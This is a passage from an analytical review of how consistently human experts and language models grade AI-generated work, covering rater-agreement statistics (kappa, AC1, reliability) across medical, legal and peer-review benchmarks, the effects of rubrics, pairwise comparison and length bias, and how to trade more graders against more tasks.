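Agreement was much higher in Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*. The study compared 16 language models with 60 practising doctors on 60 real outpatient cases. Every model wrote a report on all 60 cases and every doctor on six, for a total of 1,320 reports. Five senior specialists scored each report from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, without knowing who had written it. Their rubric referred to the patient's original records and actual treatment.

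Xie and colleagues report reliability for the mean of five specialists, which ranged from 0.748 to 0.940. To compare these values with the diabetes and mental health studies, the Spearman–Brown formula can be reversed:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For 0.748, this gives 0.748 / (5 − 4 × 0.748), or 0.37. For 0.940, it gives 0.76. The last three columns below contain single-rater values calculated this way.

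| Part of the report | Mean of five specialists, all reports | One specialist, all reports | One specialist, AI reports | One specialist, doctors' reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Western diagnosis** | 0.940 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| **Traditional diagnosis** | 0.931 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| **Medical advice** | 0.904 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| **Dosage** | 0.901 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| **Treatment principle** | 0.894 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
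| **Syndrome (pattern of signs)** | 0.892 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| **Ingredients** | 0.876 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| **Prescription** | 0.870 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| **Instructions for use** | 0.748 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

On most points, the specialists agreed more about AI reports than about doctors' reports, most likely because the AI reports varied more in quality and the worst were easy to recognise as bad. DeepSeek-R1, the best model overall, outscored the doctors' average in 58 of the 60 cases, while three models specialised in Chinese medicine almost never did. One of these, BianCang, diagnosed "Feiwei disease" in 42 of its 60 reports, including those on a patient with kidney disease and a patient with metastatic breast cancer. Another, HuatuoGPT-2, prescribed the same decoction in 32 of its reports.

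The doctors' reports probably varied less in quality than the AI reports. Doctors could choose cases that suited their specialty, and the researchers dropped seven of the original 67 doctors after checking their reports for completeness and format. If the specialists' scoring errors were equally large for both groups, the standard deviation of quality would have to be about 2.2 times as large for AI reports as for doctors' reports to explain the two figures for Western diagnosis.

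Xie and colleagues did not test this explanation. A simple check would be to recalculate reliability without the three weakest models. If the AI figures fell to about the doctors' level, spread would be enough to explain the difference. If they stayed high, something about the way models write might make their reports easier to score. Neither explanation easily fits dosage, where specialists agreed equally well about models and doctors.

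Reliability for instructions for use was higher across all reports (0.37) than within either group (about 0.27). Several models scored more than a point above the doctors on this measure, so the gap between the groups raised overall reliability, as it did in the diabetes study.

High agreement did not guarantee that the scores were right. The specialists may have agreed partly because they all compared the reports with the same patient record, and another doctor might have treated that patient differently. Xie and colleagues also warn that high scores did not mean the models prescribed as doctors do. Most of the leading general-purpose models prescribed more ingredients and larger total doses than doctors did, and models occasionally included substances from protected animals, such as pangolin scales.

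### High agreement with a low kappa

Yes-or-no verdicts can make agreement look high for another reason. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The scientists worked in the same subfields as the papers and spent 469 hours on the task. They received written guidelines but no training.

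A scientist first decided whether each criticism's main point was correct. If it was, the scientist rated the criticism's significance on a three-level scale. For criticisms rated at least marginally significant, the scientist then decided whether the evidence was sufficient. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms, from 27 papers. They agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28.

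| Criticisms written by | Both scientists: correct | One of the two: correct | Both scientists: incorrect | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human reviewers** | 470 | 87 | 11 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| **AI reviewers** | 273 | 42 | 25 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| **All** | 743 | 129 | 36 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |

The scientists called about 89% of the criticisms correct, so two of them would agree about 80% of the time by chance alone. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time on average. This rate was 20% for human reviewers' criticisms and 54% for AI reviewers' criticisms.

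The question's wording may have contributed. It asked whether the main point was both correct and clearly stated, and the guidelines told scientists to answer "not correct" if they had even slight doubt. Two scientists who understood a criticism the same way could still differ over how much doubt was enough. The AI reviewers also had to state each claim separately and quote evidence for it, which may have made their errors easier to identify. Kim and colleagues did not test either possibility.

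They prefer Gwet's AC1, named after the statistician Kilem Gwet, which gives 0.82 and which they label "almost perfect". AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If p is the share of all verdicts that are "correct", and both raters use that share, the two estimates are:

chance agreement in kappa = p² + (1 − p)²

chance agreement in AC1 = 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.889, chance agreement is 80% for kappa and 20% for AC1. AC1 assumes that raters know the answer in easy cases and guess at random in hard ones, so it counts only matching guesses as chance agreement. It estimates how many cases were guesses from how evenly the verdicts are divided. The estimate ranges from every case when half the verdicts are "correct" to almost none when nearly all are.

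That last assumption matters most when most verdicts are the same. Two raters who each called 88.9% of criticisms correct at random would have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.75. AC1 is reasonable if scientists checked most criticisms and found them sound, but misleading if they tended to accept a criticism unless something looked wrong. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which happened. AC1 also hides the difference between criticisms from human and AI reviewers, since its values for the two are nearly equal.

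The scientists' verdicts on significance were more evenly spread. They agreed 59.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.44. By kappa, they agreed slightly more about whether a criticism mattered than about whether it was true, although their percentage agreement was lower.

Physicians in a German study agreed on correctness at almost the same rate as the scientists, but with a much higher kappa. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, a test made from medical students' flashcards with one missing term. Ten physicians, given reference answers, judged five models' answers to the same 200 questions as correct or incorrect. Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.612. Verdicts were more evenly split between correct and incorrect than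 in the study of reviews, so less of the agreement could have come from chance.

Lopsided verdicts had a similar effect within MedQADE. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers by Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was right only 13.6% of the time, and on 82.9% of those by the larger Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.62 versus 0.66. Physicians could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the median physician did so for 13.7% of answers to the hardest questions in the full test. Since the agreement figures leave out abstentions, they probably overstate how well physicians would agree if they had to judge every answer.

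### What could explain the high and low values

| Study | What raters judged | Scale | Recorded or reference answer | Result for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guo and colleagues** | Diabetes advice | 1 to 5 | No | 0.09–0.32 |
| **Jafari and colleagues** | Mental health replies | 1 to 5 | No | 0.09–0.30 |
| **Xie and colleagues** | Diagnoses and prescriptions | 1 to 5 | Yes | 0.37–0.76 |
| **Kim and colleagues** | Whether a criticism was correct | Yes or no | No | 0.28 (kappa) |
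| **Philipp and colleagues** | Whether a short answer was correct | Yes or no | Yes | 0.61 (kappa) |

Experts did not consistently agree more about facts than about values. Diabetes clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about empathy. For the psychiatrists, single-rater reliability was 0.204 for both correctness and empathy.

The results fit better with the explanation that raters agree more when they have a reference answer. Agreement was highest in the two studies that provided one. In MedQADE, the same physicians judged whether answers were correct, with a reference answer, and how difficult the questions were, without one. Alpha was 0.598 for correctness and 0.208 for difficulty. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference answer, because the two judgments also concerned different things and used different scales. A wrong reference answer can also create agreement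 by leading every rater to the same mistake.

Variation in the quality of the graded work is the other strong candidate explanation. It can explain why specialists in Chinese medicine agreed more about AI reports, and why reliability in the diabetes study fell when the two sources were analysed separately. Too little variation may also explain the low agreement on accuracy in that study, if most answers from senior specialists and a current model were accurate. The studies with reference answers also included some very weak models, so comparing studies cannot separate the two explanations.

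The number of raters does not directly explain the differences in the table, because each figure is for a single rater. But a larger panel makes it less likely that one unusual rater will dominate the result, as C did for boundaries. The published confidence intervals for the diabetes and MedQADE studies do not cover this risk, because the researchers resampled the answers or questions but kept the same raters.

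The diabetes, mental health and Chinese medicine studies all used five-point scales, so the scale cannot explain why reliability was much lower in the first two. It does make them harder to compare with the yes-or-no studies, because kappa for verdicts can differ from the reliability of the underlying scores, as it did at NeurIPS.

None of the five studies varied one of these features while holding the others fixed. Researchers could do so by having clinicians score the same answers with and without a reference answer, using one group of answers that varies widely in quality and another that varies little. Some of the clinicians could also score the same answers again a month later, to show how much of their disagreement persists, as disagreement over principles should.

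## Which remedies carried over to grading AI work

People who run AI evaluations have adopted most of the remedies that exam boards, funders and hospitals tried. Adopting a remedy doesn't show that it works, so researchers have to compare grades given with and without it.

### Written criteria

Exam boards raised agreement partly by telling markers in advance what to reward. Several AI benchmarks go further and break the expected answer into separate criteria. A grader decides whether the AI's answer meets each criterion, and the score is the sum of the points.

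HealthBench, a large test of AI answers to medical questions, works this way. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and 77% of all verdicts were "met". Two physicians marking 77% of answers "met" at random would agree about 65% of the time, so kappa is about 0.37.

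Part of this agreement comes from criteria so easy that nearly every answer meets them, and it has little to do with telling good answers from bad. Differences between criteria account for 15.8% of the variance in verdicts. Excluding those differences, physicians' agreement on which answers meet the same criterion is roughly 0.25, a typical value for one expert in the older fields.

Other benchmarks report higher agreement. In *PRBench* (2025), Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues had two experts grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 law and finance tasks. Kappa was 0.589 across all criteria.

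*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two separate groups of physicians in China. Both groups graded answers by 11 models to the same 250 cases, with 30 criteria per case, giving 82,500 matched verdicts. Agreement, reported as macro-F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model, with a mean of 0.772. For "met" verdicts, F1 is twice the number of "met" verdicts the groups shared, divided by the total number of "met" verdicts from both groups. Macro-F1 averages this with the same figure for "not met". The groups marked 51% and 54% of criteria as met, so chance agreement is about 50% and kappa is about 0.54.

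The highest figure comes from LEGIT, a test in which models predict the outcome of Korean court cases. Its rubrics list the issues the court considered and its conclusion on each. Two groups of lawyers used these rubrics to grade answers to 44 problems, and *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87 for the total scores. Half of the ten points depend on whether the model predicted the court's final order, which leaves little room for opinion. The answers also came from 12 models of very different strength, so their quality probably varied widely.

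| Benchmark | What experts judged | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench** | Whether an answer met a criterion | 0.37 (calculated) |
| **ClinConsensus** | Whether an answer met a criterion | 0.54 (calculated) |
| **PRBench** | Whether an answer met a criterion | 0.59 |
| **LEGIT** | Total score out of ten | 0.87 |

Most of these values are above the 0.2 to 0.4 that is common for one expert working without a rubric. But the experts did not grade the same answers without the criteria, so we can't tell from these figures how much the criteria helped. Lee and colleagues did compare their issue-by-issue rubrics with a single score from 0 to 10, though they used language models as graders, and lawyers might respond differently. Every pair of models agreed with each other more when using the detailed rubrics, even though the models giving a single score had access to the court's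 whole judgment.

Clearer questions may also help. HealthBench's physicians had separately labelled questions that lacked context or were ambiguously worded. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high on these questions as on questions with no uncertainty, but missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference.

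### Which criteria belong, and how much they count

Experts can agree on every criterion and still disagree about which answer is better. Suppose answer A states the right legal rule but omits a filing deadline, while answer B gives the deadline but misstates the rule. Two lawyers will probably agree on whether each answer meets each criterion, which would make kappa for those four verdicts 1. But if one lawyer gives 8 points for the rule and 4 for the deadline, A wins by 8 to 4. If the other reverses the weights, B wins by the same margin.

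Fixing a benchmark's criteria and weights before grading starts hides this disagreement. In PRBench, the expert who wrote a task also wrote its 10 to 30 criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and 10. A second expert reviewed and edited them. An independent expert then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree", and Akyürek and colleagues report 93.9% agreement that the criteria were valid. But accepting a colleague's list is easier than producing the same list independently, and marking each listed criterion can't reveal one that is missing.

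ClinConsensus gives some idea of how far doctors' own answers depart from such lists. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians grade the answers, which met an average of only 10 of the 30 criteria. The physicians may have left out points they considered unimportant, or they may have written short answers.

The choice of criteria affects scores considerably. Across the 11 models in ClinConsensus, answers met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as clear communication and suitable disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the medical details of the case, so a list with a larger share of general criteria would have produced higher scores. All 30 criteria count equally, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how serious each omission is.

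Experts share some views about what belongs in a rubric. In *SurveyLens* (2026), a test of literature surveys written by AI, annotators chose which of three rubrics suited a field best. They picked the one written for that field 85.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. For judging references, the figure was 71.0%. However, it is much easier for experts to agree when choosing among finished rubrics than when writing one.

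Describing each score level does not remove the problem either. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts used a shared rubric that described the levels for qualities such as technical validity and market size, but they still applied different assumptions and thresholds.

### Comparing two answers

Research on English exams found that comparing answers produced much the same rank order as marking them. GDPval relies on comparison, but its human graders had no rubric, so it can't show which method is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on the same legal tasks with the same pool of 51 lawyers.

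Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 tasks at three levels of quality by instructing it to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth. On each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric or compared them in pairs, alternating between the two methods from task to task. They then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

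| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Single judgments that favoured the higher level** | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| **Rank correlation with the intended order, all judgments on a task combined** | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| **Median time per judgment** | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubrics did badly partly because they often failed to distinguish between the levels. On about three quarters of the criteria, answers from two different levels earned the same points. Yet when several lawyers scored the same answer, the reliability of their rubric scores was 0.442, which is fairly high for one expert. Differences between tasks may account for some of that. The lawyers could therefore agree moderately well on scores that were only weakly related to the intended quality.

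However, the better answers were also longer, so always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and had the model regenerate longer versions of the weaker ones. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 such pairs. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

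If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time when neither answer had a length advantage (the average of 70.3% and 43.7%). That is only 2.8 percentage points above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures cover different sets of answers and length may have raised rubric scores too. The longer versions may also have been better, since legal answers are often longer because they cover exceptions and details. The time saving is clear, but a preference for long answers could explain most of the apparent gain in accuracy.

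Comparison also gives less information about why an answer lost. Yang and colleagues suggest letting lawyers consult a rubric while they compare answers.

### More graders or more tasks

Averaging several raters' scores made them more reliable in all the older fields. GDPval and the freelance benchmark both used three graders, while HealthBench mostly had two. JudgmentBench collected about 17 judgments for each pair of quality levels on each task. If a single judgment is right 66.9% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time, which fits the high rank correlation for the combined comparisons. But combining judgments strengthens any shared preference for length just as much. The lawyers also mostly saw different answers from each level, so the result shows that lawyers can collectively identify the better set of instructions, which is easier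 than identifying the better of two particular answers.

An evaluator with a limited budget has to choose between more graders per task and more tasks. If graders' errors are independent, the uncertainty in a model's average score is:

variance of the average = variance between tasks / tasks + variance from graders / (tasks × graders per task)

If the total number of gradings is fixed, the first term shrinks as the number of tasks rises, while the last term stays the same. Suppose the evaluator can pay for 300 gradings of each model, the quality of a model's answers has a variance of 1 between tasks, and each grading adds an error with a variance of 2. A single grader's reliability is then 0.33, as in peer review. The last column below shows how often an answer would fail if its true quality were one point above the pass mark.

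| How the 300 gradings are spent | Standard error of the model's average | Reliability of one answer's score | Sound answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **300 tasks, 1 grader each** | 0.10 | 0.33 | 24% |
| **100 tasks, 3 graders each** | 0.13 | 0.60 | 11% |
| **30 tasks, 10 graders each** | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1% |

One grader on each of 300 tasks is best for ranking models, because the average is twice as precise as with ten graders on each of 30 tasks. For certifying one deliverable, such as a report that a client will rely on, grades on the other 299 tasks help very little. The evaluator needs several graders on that report, because a single grader would wrongly fail it about a quarter of the time.

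This comparison treats new tasks as free, but they can cost far more than grading. For the Chinese legal benchmark *LexRubric* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues spent about $154,000 on reference answers and rubrics for 872 tasks, or $177 per task. Having one expert score six models' answers to a task cost about $1.50. At those prices, $20,000 would pay for 112 tasks with one grader each or 110 tasks with three. With the variances in the example, the extra graders would reduce the standard error from 0.16 to 0.12. Several graders per task can therefore be the better choice, even for ranking models, when tasks cost much more to write than to grade.

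### Training, discussion and blinding

Exam boards train markers on answers with agreed marks and keep checking the markers' work during marking. PRBench adopted something like their qualifying test by requiring professionals to pass an assessment before contributing. Agreement among the experts who passed doesn't show what effect the assessment had. In the mental health study by Jafari and colleagues, psychiatrists practised on sample answers and their ratings still had low reliability, but the study had no untrained group for comparison.

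In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, graded samples and a course guide brought language models' grades closer to the human average, but the models' rankings still barely matched the human rankings. An evaluator could give samples to half of the human graders of AI work to test whether samples help them more than they helped the models.

Discussion made panels of scientists and pairs of doctors agree among themselves, but hardly increased their agreement with other groups. SummEval's experts also agreed much more after seeing one another's scores, but SummEval had no second expert panel to compare them with.

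Some benchmarks use several experts to improve the criteria rather than the verdicts. For LexRubric, legal experts wrote separate draft rubrics for each task and then merged them into one. Separate drafts give each expert a chance to notice something the others missed. The freelance benchmark settled disagreements over verdicts by majority vote, which made pass verdicts rarer but not necessarily more accurate.

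Anaesthetists judged the same care more harshly when the patient suffered permanent harm, which shows the value of blinding in medicine. Blinding is also common in AI evaluation. GDPval removed model names, and the clinicians in the diabetes study were not told who had written each answer. Neither study had a second group grade the same work with the names visible, so neither measured the effect of blinding. Other clues also remain after names are removed. The diabetes clinicians could often tell who had written an answer, and length alone strongly affected the lawyers' choices in JudgmentBench.

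### Correcting for severity

Severity accounted for a large part of the disagreement between instructors in Starch's study, but it mattered much less among conference reviewers and hardly matters in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance in HealthBench verdicts to stable differences between physicians. Correcting perfectly for those differences would raise kappa only from 0.37 to about 0.38. When they removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

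They attribute another 81.8% of the variance to particular cases and describe it as noise, meaning that physicians react differently to the same answer or are inconsistent. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no separate term for the quality of each answer, so real differences between answers are included in the 81.8%. Judging by how often physicians disagreed, about 60% of the total variance is disagreement over particular cases and about 20% is differences in quality that both physicians recognised.

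Yes-or-no criteria probably help to keep severity low, because they give a harsh grader fewer ways to mark an answer down. On a five-point scale with only three raters, one person's standard can affect the scores far more. One psychiatrist in the mental health study gave nearly every answer a 2 for boundaries. Correcting for severity would have removed most of the difference between that psychiatrist's scores and the other raters', but it would also have hidden their disagreement about what an AI should tell its users.

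### Graders who consult the same AI

Averaging works best when graders make different mistakes, and graders who consult the same language model may start to make the same ones. Banning language models may not prevent this, as the ICML conference found in 2026. It banned some reviewers from using them and allowed others to use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Among the reviewers and papers eligible for either policy, the organisers assigned some at random.

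*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that 165 of the 732 survey respondents under the ban, or 22.5%, said they had used a language model anyway. The survey was anonymous and voluntary, and it left out reviewers whom the conference had already caught, so the true share could be higher or lower. In a sample of reviews, software that detects AI-written text classified as human-written 48.2% of those from people randomly assigned to the ban and 35.4% of those from people randomly assigned to the looser policy. Such software makes mistakes, but the gap suggests the ban reduced use without ending it.

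If 22.5% of graders secretly used the same model and were assigned to panels at random, about 13% of three-person panels would include at least two of them. Reviewers who used language models mostly did so to edit their own text (73.8%) or to understand the paper (66.5%). Editing is unlikely to change a score much, but two reviewers who rely on the same mistaken summary could miss the same flaw. The risk is greater in AI evaluation because the model a grader consults may be the one that wrote the answer.

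The trial did not measure whether shared tools made reviewers' errors more alike. It compared scores, decisions, confidence, and the length and quality of reviews, and found almost no effect on the first three. Papers randomly moved to the ban averaged 3.31 out of 6, and those under the looser policy averaged 3.32. Averages can stay the same even if errors become more correlated. Correlated errors would tend to spread papers' average scores further apart, but the spread was slightly smaller under the looser policy (a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 0.74). This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because many reviewers under the ban also used language models, and these tools might have made individual scores less extreme. A more direct test would check whether two reviews of the same paper agree more often when both reviewers are allowed to use AI.

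### Committees of models

Language models can also replace the human graders, and they usually agree with one another more than people do. *APRES* had four models from OpenAI and Google rank conference papers by comparing them two at a time, then counted the top 25% as accepted. Many pairs of models disagreed on a smaller share of papers than the human committees at NeurIPS, which reached opposite decisions on 23% to 26%. But some pairs of models from different companies agreed less than a random baseline.

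The comparison with NeurIPS favours the models. Each human committee had many members who saw only a few papers each, so severity and taste varied from paper to paper. In *APRES*, one model judged every paper using the same rubric, so running it again is more like asking the same reviewer twice than recruiting a new committee.

Models agree closely when they apply detailed rubrics, too. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), where average scores were around 0.87, model graders from the same family differed by 0.021 on average and those from different families by 0.039. For LexRubric, Chen and colleagues had four models grade answers by 18 models, including two of the graders. The main grader's ranking correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the other three graders' rankings, but at only 0.80 with those of legal experts. This is partly because the experts ranked only six models on 50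 tasks, while the full set of 18 included several very weak models that any grader would put last.

None of this shows that the models' verdicts are correct, because a model can apply the wrong standard consistently. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Having GPT-5.1 grade the same answers again would not have revealed that gap, and the gap doesn't show whether the model or the physicians were right.

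Reviewers can agree with one another because they all missed the same error, so planting errors in the work tests correctness more directly than measuring agreement. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. GPT-4 could identify certain flaws.
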